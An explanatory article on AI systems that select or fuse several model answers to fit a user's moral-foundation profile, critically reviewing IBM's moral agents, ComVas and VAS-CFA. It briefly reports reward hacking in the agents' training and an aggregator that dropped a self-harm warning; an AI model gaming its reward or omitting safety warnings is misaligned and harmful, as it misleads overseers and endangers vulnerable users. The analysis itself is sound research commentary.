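# Choosing and combining several AI answers to fit a user's moral preferences

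## How several answers can be matched to one user's morals

A large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, can write many different answers to the same question. If someone asks a chatbot whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, one answer may put loyalty to the friend first, another fairness to the other students, and another respect for the school's rules. Researchers have built systems that produce several such answers and then pick one, or merge several, to fit the user's moral preferences. The answers a system produces for one question, before the user sees any of them, are *candidates*, and together they form the *candidate pool*. *Selection* means showing the user one candidate, chosen by a score. *Fusion* means writing a new answer from several candidates, and *aggregation* covers both.

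### Why one model gives different answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts these numbers into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token at random, which is called *sampling*. An early pick can determine what the rest of the answer argues, since text that begins "It would be wrong" will usually go on to defend that verdict.

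A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If $z_i$ is the model's number for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the only two possible tokens are "wrong", with a score of 2, and "fine", with a score of 1, sampling at a temperature of 1 gives "wrong" 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2.

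Answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers. A different order gives a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change the top token.

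### Why one answer can suit some users badly

After a language model's first training, developers usually tune it on people's judgements of which answers are better. They often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score how well an answer meets some standard, and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, point out that a single score can reflect users' preferences only on average. If 70 users in 100 want advice that puts family duty first and 30 want advice that puts personal freedom first, a model tuned to the average will tend to put family duty first for all 100.

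Matching answers to a user's morals matters more for some questions than for others. According to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), one common standard works well where people agree, as on factual questions, but on career advice or social dilemmas the model often takes a stance that doesn't fit the user.

The best measurement of the misfit comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and chose among four answers to each: two that leaned opposite ways on some value, one balanced answer, and one default answer from a Llama model. The analysis used two broad dimensions from cross-national values research, secular against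 traditional, and self-expression against survival (roughly, personal autonomy against economic and physical security). In every country, people's preferences spread over all four corners of this space. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models of the time. The English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner and matched only 41% of human preference scores. The study measured cultural values, not moral foundations (discussed below). The 41% figure is also approximate, because an AI judge with 80–91% accuracy placed the models' answers, but the pattern held for all 21 models.

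The same study found that four answers sampled from one model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged over models, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because random variation in wording need not produce variation in values. Asking one model, in a single prompt, to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. A system that selects among candidates can only return one of the answers it is given, so a user with traditional values gains little from selection among four secular answers.

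### Four steps from a question to a fitted answer

These systems all generate several candidate answers, obtain the user's moral preferences, score the answers against those preferences, and then select one or combine several.

A system can get candidate answers by sampling one model repeatedly, asking one model for varied answers, or using several models. An IBM system uses five *moral agents*, language models each fine-tuned to answer in line with one moral value.

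A user can state their moral preferences by filling in a questionnaire or setting a number for each value, or the system can infer them from the user's earlier choices and ratings. Stated preferences are easier to check, but people may not know how a number on a questionnaire will affect the advice they get. Inferred preferences may reflect something other than morals, such as a liking for short answers.

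The scores usually come from a reward model, or from a language model instructed to grade each candidate on each value. Showing the user the highest-scoring of $N$ sampled candidates is called *best-of-N*. One best-of-N experiment re-ranks eight answers by how much toxic language each user tolerates. The method works only as well as the score it uses. When Adams and colleagues picked the answer that a general-purpose reward model scored highest, it matched a wide range of moral profiles about as well as a randomly picked answer did. Fusion can combine good points from several candidates, but it produces a new text that has not been scored.

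Researchers sometimes also report *oracle selection*, which picks the candidate closest to a *reference answer* that a person wrote or preferred. A working system can't do this, because it has no reference answer for a real user's question. The result is an upper limit on how well any selector could do with those candidates. However, the closest of eight candidates will always be at least as close as the average one, even if the eight differ only by chance. A high limit therefore shows that the candidates vary, but it doesn't show whether a user's preferences could guide a system to the right one.

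### Moral foundations and the moral profile

Most of this work borrows its list of values from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed. The theory describes moral judgement in terms of a few basic concerns, the *moral foundations*: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later addition. The theory's authors never gave one fixed definition of each, so Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, wrote working definitions for the people labelling their data:

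| Foundation | What it consists in wanting | A rule that expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Others to be safe, healthy and happy | Don't abuse your children |
| Fairness | Equal or equitable treatment | Parents shouldn't have a favourite child |
| Liberty | People to make their own decisions | People may practise their own religion |
| Loyalty | Unity, and kept promises within a group | Be there for your family |
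| Authority | Respect for roles, duties, privacy and order | Respect your teachers |
| Sanctity | People and things to be clean, pure and holy | Don't take drugs |

The boundaries between moral categories are partly a matter of convention. In this scheme, sharing someone's medical information without permission counts as a violation of authority, though many people would probably call it a violation of care or liberty.

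A *moral profile* turns the list into numbers. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (Dognin, Rios and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the IBM system, defines it as a vector $c = (c_1, \ldots, c_n)$, where $c_i$ is how strongly the user holds value $i$. There is some evidence that such numbers capture real differences between people. When Ziems and colleagues gave their annotators a short questionnaire on the five core foundations, liberal-leaning annotators put more weight on care and fairness than on the rest, while conservative-leaning ones spread their weight more evenly.

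### Two ways to score a candidate

Suppose that a scorer has given each candidate a number between 0 and 1 for every value. There are two common ways to compare those numbers with the profile. Dognin and colleagues use a weighted sum. If $r_i$ is the candidate's score on value $i$, the total is

$$r \cdot c = r_1c_1 + r_2c_2 + \cdots + r_nc_n$$

and the highest total wins. Adams and colleagues use distance, and the lowest figure wins:

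$$d = \sqrt{(r_1-c_1)^2 + \cdots + (r_n-c_n)^2}$$

The two can give different results for the same user and the same answers. In an invented case with only care and authority, a user's profile is 0.9 for care and 0.3 for authority. The user's manager has ordered staff not to tell customers about a fault in a heater, and the user asks what to do. Candidate A advises pressing the manager to warn customers today and going up the chain of command if the manager refuses. Candidate B advises warning the customers directly, whatever the manager thinks. Candidate C advises quitting and leaving the problem to others.

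| Candidate | Care | Authority | Weighted sum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.125 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Choosing by weighted sum gives A, which scores $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.90 \times 0.3 = 1.125$. Choosing by distance gives B, which is within 0.05 of the profile on both values, whereas A exceeds the profile by 0.6 on authority.

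The disagreement comes from what the number 0.3 means. Under the weighted sum, it is how much authority matters to the user, so an answer that respects authority gets a small bonus and never a penalty. Under distance, it is how much respect for authority the user wants an answer to show, which is only a little, so an answer that shows a lot is wrong for them. Both readings are reasonable, but a questionnaire on how much someone cares about authority seems to me closer to the first.

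With weights of zero or more, the weighted sum can never favour a candidate that scores lower on every value. A beats B and C on both care and authority, so it wins for any profile, including the reverse profile of 0.3 for care and 0.9 for authority. The profile affects the choice only when no candidate scores highest on every value. If A is replaced with a candidate D that scores 0.50 on care and 0.95 on authority, the first user gets B (0.87 against 0.735 for D) and the reverse user gets D (1.005 against 0.57 for B).

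Matching by distance handles indifference to a value poorly. On the scale that Adams and colleagues use, 0.5 marks an answer that is neutral on a value, and 0 marks one that all three annotators saw as going against it. A target of 0.3 for authority therefore favors advice that goes mildly against authority. A user who doesn't care about authority wants it left out of the calculation. A weight of zero does that in the weighted sum, but no target level does it under distance, so the designer has to leave authority out of the target.

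### The Moral Integrity Corpus

Several experiments in this area draw on the Moral Integrity Corpus, which Ziems and colleagues released in 2022. They began with nearly five million questions from AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, and used word lists to keep 217,700 that touched on morals and invited an opinion. They put each question to three chatbots, BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo. Further filtering left a corpus of about 38,000 question-and-reply pairs.

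Three annotators worked separately on each question and reply, and each wrote a *rule of thumb*, a short general judgement about right and wrong that bears on the reply. For example, one question asks about smoking marijuana illegally, and the chatbot replies that it helps with anxiety. Relevant rules include "using harmful substances is bad", "breaking the law is wrong", "trying recreational drugs is okay", and "people should be free to use any treatment that works". The reply breaks the first two and agrees with the others. Each annotator then recorded whether the reply agreed with the rule, how many people worldwide would accept the rule, how serious it is to break it, and which moral foundations it involves. Finally, the annotator wrote a revised answer that was either neutral or in line with the rule.

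Those revised answers are convenient as reference answers, but each one reflects the morals of whoever wrote it. The 186 annotators all lived in the United States, and only a quarter leaned conservative. Two annotators could write opposite revised answers to the same question, and both would be correct by the corpus's standards. The moral labels are also noisy. When new annotators labelled the same rules, agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

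### Why word overlap is a weak measure of moral fit

The easiest way to test a system against a reference answer is to measure how much of the reference's wording it reproduces. *ROUGE-L* finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each answer.

ROUGE-L can score an answer that contradicts the annotator above one that agrees. In an example from the corpus, a chatbot is asked whether it is acceptable to discipline a stranger's child. It replies "I think it's acceptable to discipline a perfect stranger's child", which the annotator revises to "I don't think it's okay to discipline stranger's children". The reply has ten words and the revision nine, and they share six in order (*I, think, it's, to, discipline, stranger's*), so the ROUGE-L score, counting whole words, is $2 \times 6 / (10 + 9)$,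 or 0.63. The answer "No, only parents should do that" agrees with the annotator but would score 0 because it shares no words with the revision. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) describes both failures in general terms, and found that ROUGE scores correlated at only 0.47 with human judgements of how similar two sentences are, compared with 0.92 for a neural model trained for the purpose.

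*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) was meant to recognize paraphrases that word-overlap measures miss. It uses a language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that depends on its context, matches each token to the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities in both directions. For the reference "people like foreign cars", older overlap measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", and matching by meaning is supposed to reverse that.

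It works much less well for telling opposite verdicts apart, which is what matters here. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, review several studies in which scores from BERTScore and similar metrics barely changed when "not" was added. Words with opposite meanings cause the same problem because they appear in similar contexts. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives an example of two sentences that differ only in "happiness" and "anger" but still score 0.85.

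Raw BERTScores also cluster near the top of the scale. In *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to open-ended Reddit questions, real answers scored between 85.3% and 86.6%, and randomly mismatched ones scored 84.2%. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suggest rescaling a score $R$ to $(R-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the score for random matches. With *RECOM*'s 84.2% as $b$, 86.6% becomes about 15%. The gap is similarly small in the Moral Integrity Corpus, where a rule of thumb picked at random scored 89.6 against the human-written rules and the best model scored 93.5.

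A higher ROUGE-L or BERTScore may mean only that a system's answers match the reference answers in length, phrasing and topic. Even a perfect measure of agreement with the reference would only measure agreement with one annotator, who may not share the user's morals. Ratings from the users themselves, or labels for the values each answer expresses, come closer to measuring whether an answer fits the user's morals.

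### Three comparisons

Even if the measure is sound and the system scores well on it, an experiment needs three comparisons to show that the user's preferences produced the result.

The obvious comparison is with the *single-answer baseline*, the one answer the model gives without aggregation. If the system can't beat that baseline, the extra computation hasn't improved the result. But an improvement could have many causes, especially if the candidates come from different or better-tuned models than the baseline does.

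Comparing the chosen answer with a random candidate from the same pool isolates the effect of choosing, since both come from the same source. The comparison is a little less clean for a fused answer, because the fusing model also rewrites the text and may improve it in ways unrelated to morals.

Passing the first two comparisons doesn't show that the user's own profile improved the choice, because a scorer that favours clear, kind and sensible answers will beat a random pick for nearly everyone. Running the same method with the same pool and scorer, but another person's profile, tests whether the profile matters. In the heater example, the weighted sum returns A both for the user who prizes care and for the reverse user who prizes authority. If both like A, the system will pass the first two comparisons easily, but swapping the profiles will change nothing. A gentler version of this control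 uses the *population-mean profile*, the average over all users. If it does as well as the user's own profile, the system has found what people in general like and didn't need the user's preferences.

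## Five moral agents and a trained aggregator

In March 2024 Dognin and colleagues at IBM published an early system for fitting whole answers to a user's moral profile. Five moral agents, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, answer the user's question separately. A sixth model, the *aggregator*, uses the question and the profile to fuse the five answers into one new answer. The system's scores are out of date because the experiment used Open Assistant 12B and Llama 2, models from 2023 that current ones far surpass. But later researchers have reused the design and measured their own systems against it.

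The stated goal is a high weighted sum $r \cdot c$ of an answer's scores and the user's profile. In principle, each profile has its own best model:

$$\pi^*(c) = \arg\max_{\pi} J_c(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a model and $J_c(\pi)$ is the weighted sum its answers reach on average for a user with profile $c$. Because training a separate model for every user is impractical, the IBM team trained one agent per value, once, and used the aggregator to balance the values.

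### Turning moral judgements into rewards

Each agent needed a reward model to score answers on its value. The team built these from Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 dataset of 292,000 rules of thumb about what people do in short everyday stories. Annotators had attached a moral judgement to each action. The team labelled negative judgements 0 and neutral or positive ones 1, then trained one classifier per value to predict the label. An answer's reward is the classifier's estimated probability that its label is 1.

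Because neutral and positive share a group, an answer can earn nearly the full reward for loyalty without arguing from loyalty. Suppose a user asks whether to report a friend who cheated. "It depends how serious it was" contains nothing disloyal, so the loyalty classifier should score it close to 1, and a passionate defence of standing by one's friends can't score much higher. The reward therefore mainly steers an agent away from answers that look disloyal.

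The team trained the classifiers on actions in stories, then used them on a different kind of text, answers to questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus. Ziems and colleagues ran a related test when they built that corpus. They had GPT-2, a small language model, learn to write rules of thumb from Social Chemistry and then write rules for the corpus's conversations. Its rules had a ROUGE-L score of 26.5 out of 100, about the same as rules picked at random (26.2). GPT-2 models trained on the corpus itself scored between 33 and 52, depending on the decoding method. Human raters, however, gave the transferred model's rules 3.68 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 2.37 for random rules and 4.03 for human-written ones. Some moral understanding therefore seems to carry over, but writing rules is a different task from scoring answers, and Dognin and colleagues give no accuracy figures for their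 classifiers on either kind of text.

### Training the five agents

All five agents began as copies of Open Assistant 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The team then tuned each copy with *proximal policy optimization*, a reinforcement learning method. After each batch of answers, this method adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how much a single update can change the model.

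In *ComVas*, a paper on the system's web demonstration at the IJCAI conference in 2024, Padhi, Dognin and colleagues describe how the team decided when to stop training. Reinforcement learning can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to write text that scores well but reads badly. After each pass through the 28,160 training questions, the researchers checked the agents' English by eye. The English got worse in all five agents after the second pass, so they kept the versions from that point. Each agent took about two hours to train on five graphics processors.

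The team then gave each agent 5,000 questions from the corpus that it hadn't met in training, and averaged the classifier's scores for its answers:

| Value | Open Assistant before tuning | Agent tuned for that value | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 74.4% | 98.2% | 23.8 |
| Care | 74.7% | 96.7% | 22.0 |
| Sanctity | 78.4% | 93.1% | 14.7 |
| Authority | 91.6% | 98.8% | 7.3 |
| Fairness | 85.2% | 92.4% | 7.2 |

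The tuning clearly raised the agents' scores, but the table is weaker evidence about their morals, because the same classifiers produced both the training rewards and these test scores. An agent that had learned to exploit a quirk in its classifier would have scored just as well. Ratings from people, or from a classifier trained on other data, would have revealed this.

The table also omits each agent's scores on the other four values. All five agents may have learned to write mild, inoffensive answers, which the classifiers would score highly on every value. In that case the five candidate answers would give much the same advice, and a user's profile would make little difference to the final answer. Scoring every agent on every value would show whether the care agent and the loyalty agent differ.

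### What the aggregator learns to do

The aggregator also starts from Open Assistant 12B. The team trained it by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means showing a model many inputs, each paired with the output it should produce. Here, each input is a question, a moral profile and the five agents' answers, and the output is the revised answer that one of the corpus's annotators wrote for that question. The team used 91,000 samples for training, 11,400 for validation and 11,400 for testing.

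Training minimizes a quantity called *cross-entropy loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the annotator's answer, one token at a time. For one sample it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p_\theta\left(y_j \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1},\; x,\; t_1, \ldots, t_5,\; c\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $t_1$ to $t_5$ are the agents' answers, $c$ is the profile, $y_j$ is the $j$-th of the $\ell$ tokens in the annotator's answer, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training can change. If the model gives the annotator's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds only 0.11 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training looks for the weights with the lowest total loss over all $N$ samples:

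$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}^{(i)}$$

The team trained a small add-on to the model, called a low-rank adapter, and left the original 12 billion weights unchanged. Training took 21,600 steps of 256 samples each, or about 60 passes through the data.

This objective does not include the weighted sum $r \cdot c$. The sum formally defines the goal, but no part of the finished system computes it. The aggregator is trained only to predict what an annotator wrote, not to produce an answer that scores well on the user's values.

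The objective also doesn't directly reward the aggregator for using the agents' answers. The annotators never saw those answers, because they wrote their revisions in 2022 or earlier, in response to three older chatbots. The agents' answers lower the loss only if they make the annotator's words easier to predict. Otherwise, the model will learn to ignore them.

### The comparison with other systems

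Dognin and colleagues compared the aggregator with four baselines. The first was Open Assistant 12B itself, giving a single answer without any moral instruction. The next two were chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their prompts defined the desired values and gave five example questions and answers from the corpus for each value. The fourth was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model again, with the agents' answers in place of the examples and an instruction to merge those answers.

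| System | Has the agents' answers | How it gets the user's values | Examples from the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained aggregator | Yes | Profile | 91,000 in training |
| Llama-2-13B told to merge | Yes | Definitions in the prompt | None |
| Llama-2-13B and 7B, prompted | No | Definitions in the prompt | 5 per value in the prompt |
| Open Assistant 12B | No | Not at all | None |

The measure was four versions of ROUGE, which count shared words, word pairs and sequences. The trained aggregator scored highest overall. Llama-2-13B, which was only prompted to merge the agents' answers, scored lowest. Open Assistant and the ordinary Llama models fell in between.

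The published chart has no numbers on its bars, but the scale in the version by Padhi and colleagues ends at 0.14, so even the best score is very low. A ROUGE-L of 0.14 means that a ten-word reference answer and a twenty-word system answer share about two words in the same order. The systems therefore differ by a word or so per answer, which is far too little to show which one agrees more often with the annotators.

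The system beat a single answer by a small margin on a poor measure, but the comparison doesn't include the individual agents. A user who cares mainly about loyalty could read the loyalty agent's answer instead, and the 2024 results don't show whether the aggregator improves on it.

### Aggregation or imitation

The aggregator's training offers a simpler explanation for its lead than the one Dognin and colleagues give, which is better alignment with human values. The aggregator learned from 91,000 of the corpus's revised answers, and the team tested how closely it matched more answers of the same kind. The baselines saw at most a handful of examples.

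The style of the revised answers makes this a practical concern. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion*, observed that the revised answers in the same corpus are typically brief, with only one or two moral ideas, whereas chatbots write longer answers on several themes. Any model that learns to write as briefly as the annotators will gain ROUGE points, whatever it does with the moral agents' answers.

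The poor result for the prompted merger fits this explanation. Llama-2-13B had the agents' answers and definitions of the wanted values but no training on the revised answers. It came last, behind the same model with examples from the corpus in its prompt and no agents' answers. Those two setups differ in both the examples and the agents' answers, so comparing them can't show which mattered. Llama-2-13B may also just have been bad at merging. A 2023 model of that size could easily lose track of five answers, and a current model might do much better with the same prompt.

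The missing control is simple: train the same Open Assistant model on the same 91,000 samples, with the agents' answers left out of the input. If it scores as well as the full system, the five agents added nothing that ROUGE can detect. A few variations on that run would separate the other ingredients:

| Change to the full system | What a drop in score would show |
|---|---|
| Remove the agents' answers | The agents' answers help |
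| Replace them with five answers from untuned Open Assistant | Tuning the agents for moral values helps, beyond having several drafts |
| Remove the profile | The profile helps |
| At test time, use another annotator's profile | The aggregator adapts to the profile it receives |

Dognin and colleagues report none of these. The last one doesn't even need a new training run.

The corpus's data split may also inflate the trained model's results. Ziems and colleagues put each pair of question and chatbot reply in only one part of the data, but they asked three chatbots every question, so a question can appear in the training data with one chatbot's reply and in the test data with another's. The aggregator's input doesn't include the reply, so it gets the same question in both cases. After about 60 passes through the training data, it may have partly memorized how annotators answered. It is unclear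 how many test questions this affects, but a model trained without the agents' answers would have the same advantage, which is another reason to want it as the baseline.

### Whose morals the profiles describe

Dognin and colleagues say only that each sample's moral profile comes from the Moral Integrity Corpus. The profile could be the annotators' scores on the moral questionnaire, which would describe real people, or the moral foundation labels on their rules of thumb, each of which describes a single judgement on a single question.

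The paper doesn't make clear whether the team used the labels or the questionnaire scores. The labels look more likely, because the prompted baselines received definitions and examples for a set of "desired" morals. This suggests that each value was either on or off, whereas questionnaire scores would give every annotator some degree of every value. The web demonstration also uses an on-off list.

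If the profiles do come from the labels, they would give the aggregator a hint about the answer it has to predict, namely the moral concern the annotator had in mind just before writing it. The same annotator might appeal to authority on a question about drugs and to care on one about pets, so such a profile wouldn't describe anyone's morals in general. A good score would show that the system can write an answer around a named moral concern, which is useful, but not that it can fit a person's moral preferences.

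Labels also only roughly indicate whether a rule condemns or defends the chatbot's reply. In the corpus's marijuana example, Ziems and colleagues associate the rule that using harmful substances is bad with care, and the rule that people should be free to use any treatment that works with both care and liberty. The IBM system has no liberty agent and no liberty entry in the profile, so both rules give the same profile, care alone, although the first condemns the reply and the second defends it. They associate a third rule, that trying recreational drugs is okay, with liberty only, so it would leave the profile empty.

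If the profiles come from the questionnaires instead, they describe real people, but the aggregator could score well by learning how individual annotators write. The 186 annotators wrote roughly 114,000 revised answers, an average of more than 600 each. The data isn't split by annotator, so people who wrote test answers probably wrote many training answers too. An annotator's five questionnaire scores could then almost identify them. The aggregator might learn that a certain combination of scores goes with short, blunt sentences, which would raise its ROUGE score without improving moral fit.

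The corpus would have supported a much better test. Three annotators worked on each question and reply, so the test set often contains several revised answers to one question, each with its own profile. Researchers could give the aggregator one annotator's profile and check whether its answer is closer to that annotator's revision than to the other two. An even better test would have people judge which revision the answer agrees with. Without such a test, the 2024 experiment offers no evidence that a user's own preferences caused any of the gain.

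### ComVas and a warning that disappeared

ComVas, short for Contextual Moral Values Alignment System, makes the five agents and the aggregator available on a web page. The user types a question and selects one or more of the five values. The page shows the aggregator's answer, followed by seven others for comparison. Five come from the moral agents, one from an ordinary model that isn't given the user's choice, and one from an ordinary model with definitions of the chosen values in its prompt.

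Selecting values from a list is easier than filling in a questionnaire, and a user can see at once what changes when they pick a different value. It is also coarser than the profile in the theory, where each value has a degree. Someone who values care highly and fairness slightly can only select both or leave one out. Padhi and colleagues again report the ROUGE comparison but no user ratings, so it is unknown whether people found the answers closer to their own morals.

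Their paper includes one worked example. The user writes that their girlfriend has threatened to kill herself if they break up with her that evening, asks what to do, and selects care and fairness. The care agent says the user should respond with concern for her well-being even if they suspect manipulation. It adds that "Threats of self-harm should always be taken seriously". The fairness agent suggests involving a neutral third party, such as a therapist or mediator, for a fair and balanced conversation.

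The aggregator's answer leaves out the care agent's warning, the most important point in that agent's answer, even though the user had put care on the list. It opens with "Respect your girlfriend's right to make decisions about her own life", then repeats the fairness agent's suggestion almost word for word, dropping only "fair and" from a 26-word sentence. It ends with praise for this approach as respecting autonomy and promoting fairness.

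The new opening makes things worse. After a threat of suicide, a sentence about her right to make decisions about her own life can easily sound like advice not to step in. Neither of the two agents' answers contains this idea, which is closest to liberty, a value the system doesn't offer. It may have come from one of the three agents whose answers the paper doesn't print, or from the aggregator's usual phrasing. None of the three printed answers includes the most urgent advice in such a case, which is to contact emergency services or a crisis line, so the care agent's answer was also incomplete.

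The training objective helps explain why the aggregator loses important content. Cross-entropy weights every token of the reference answer equally, whether it belongs to a warning or a polite phrase. The reference answers are brief, so the aggregator learns to be brief and has to drop most of what the five agents write. Training never penalizes it for dropping a candidate's most important sentence. ROUGE wouldn't detect a missing warning either, unless the annotator's answer happened to use the warning's words.

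One example can't show how often this happens. But Padhi and colleagues chose it to illustrate the system, so it is unlikely to be among the system's worst answers.

Selecting the care agent's answer instead of fusing the candidates would have kept the warning but left out the suggestion of a therapist. Fusion is meant to keep both, but here it kept only the less urgent one. A designer who wants fusion could add a step that compares the merged answer with the candidates and restores any missing safety warning, whichever values the user selected. ComVas partly remedies the problem by also showing the care agent's answer after the merged one, but a chatbot that displayed only the merged answer would hide the loss.

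### The 2025 version

Dognin, Rios and colleagues presented a later version, *Contextual value alignment*, at ICASSP 2025, a signal processing conference. Its abstract describes much the same system, trained on the same corpus, which combines a subset of the possible answers. The one difference in wording is that the aggregator takes account of features of the user's moral preferences, rather than features of the user's input as in the 2024 abstract. This may be a change of emphasis more than of method, since the 2024 aggregator already received a profile.

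The 2025 work has two variants, CVA-GS and CVA-GS-DYN, the second of them dynamic. Wu and colleagues list scores for both beside their own system's:

| Variant | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| CVA-GS | 0.1120 | 0.8728 |
| CVA-GS-DYN | 0.1450 | 0.8754 |

They don't explain how the dynamic variant differs, and the 2025 abstract doesn't mention it. A follow-up paper, *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026), describes the 2025 aggregator as one that "selects or combines" the agents' answers according to the user's profile. The name "dynamic" could mean that this variant picks which agents to draw on for each question, but that is a guess.

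Whatever the change was, its effect is small. BERTScore rises by 0.0026, on a measure where even unrelated texts score high. ROUGE-L rises by almost a third in relative terms, but for a ten-word reference and a twenty-word answer, that is an increase from about 1.7 shared words to 2.2.

Wu and colleagues compare both variants with single moral agents and other merging methods. They don't report results for a model trained on the revised answers without the agents' help, or for a test with another person's profile. We can't tell from these scores whether the dynamic variant uses the moral agents better than its predecessor did or only imitates the annotators more closely.

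## Splitting answers into single moral claims and ranking them

ComVas lost the care agent's warning when it condensed five answers into one short one. In March 2026, Wu and colleagues at Fordham University and IBM published VAS-CFA (Value Alignment System using Combinatorial Fusion Analysis), which splits the five agents' answers into single moral claims, ranks the claims and rewrites the top one as the answer. Its results were closer to the corpus's revised answers than those of any single agent or of IBM's two 2025 variants. That lead is hard to interpret because the system used the revised answer when choosing the claim. The system also has no input for the user's morals.

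### From five answers to a pool of claims

Like IBM's agents, the five agents here start from Open Assistant 12B. In place of a reward model and reinforcement learning, the team used *direct preference optimization*, which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the standard form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

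Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the rejected one less likely. It starts at 0.69 and, at the team's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, drops to 0.49 if the preferred answer becomes ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely.

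The pairs come from the Moral Integrity Corpus, presumably with the annotator's revised answer as the preferred one and the chatbot's original reply as the rejected one. Wu and colleagues explain in their August 2026 follow-up paper that each agent was trained only on samples labeled with its moral foundation. The label doesn't show whether a rule supports or opposes that foundation, so the loyalty agent learns how annotators write when loyalty is at stake, which may not be the same as learning to argue for loyalty.

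Each agent answers the user's question, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, splits the answers into claims. In the March paper's example, the care agent writes: "Promoting intelligence should be prioritized to ensure your child grows up healthy and prosperous". The split produces three claims:

- "Promoting intelligence should be prioritized"
- "Ensuring your child grows up healthy is important"
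- "Ensuring your child grows up prosperous is important"

Wu and colleagues split answers into single moral claims for two reasons. Whole answers may contradict each other, so merging them can produce diluted or incoherent advice. The revised answers in the corpus are also brief.

Splitting an answer can also separate a claim from its reason. In the care agent's sentence, the child's health and prosperity are the reason for promoting intelligence. After the split, the claim about intelligence has no reason attached, and the claims about health and prosperity are ones nobody would dispute. Splitting could do more damage to advice that depends on an "if" or an "unless". A warning about self-harm would become its own claim, but VAS-CFA passes on only one claim, so the user would see the warning only if it were the one chosen.

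### Scoring the claims

A classifier scores every claim on all five foundations. The team used a small ready-made model to turn each revised answer into a list of numbers, then fitted logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to predict the answer's moral labels. A high loyalty score means that the claim resembles answers that annotators linked to loyalty. Like the labels, the score doesn't show whether a claim supports or rejects a foundation, so a claim that dismisses loyalty could score as high as one that defends it. The March paper gives no accuracy figure for the classifier, which was trained on answers people wrote but scores fragments that a machine cut out.

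Wu and colleagues treat each column of scores as a separate *scoring system* and name the five systems after the five agents. But the same classifier gives every claim all five scores, whichever agent wrote it. So differences between the "care" and "loyalty" systems are differences between two of the classifier's outputs, and they don't show that the care agent and the loyalty agent gave different advice.

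### Averaging scores or averaging ranks

*Combinatorial fusion analysis* is a family of methods for combining scoring systems, which D. Frank Hsu, one of the VAS-CFA team, has worked on for more than two decades. It can average the systems' scores for each claim, or turn each system's scores into ranks and average those. If system $A_j$ gives claim $d$ the score $s_{A_j}(d)$ and the rank $r_{A_j}(d)$, with 1 as the best rank, the averages over $t$ systems are

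$$s(d) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} s_{A_j}(d) \qquad\qquad r(d) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} r_{A_j}(d)$$

The highest average score or the lowest average rank wins. Here is an invented example with three systems, for a user who asks whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. Ranks are in brackets.

| Claim | Care | Loyalty | Fairness | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
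| Talk to your friend before telling anyone | 0.60 (1) | 0.50 (1) | 0.30 (2) | 0.47 | 1.33 |
| Cheating hurts friends who studied honestly | 0.55 (2) | 0.45 (2) | 0.90 (1) | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| Exams are stressful | 0.10 (3) | 0.15 (3) | 0.10 (3) | 0.12 | 3.00 |

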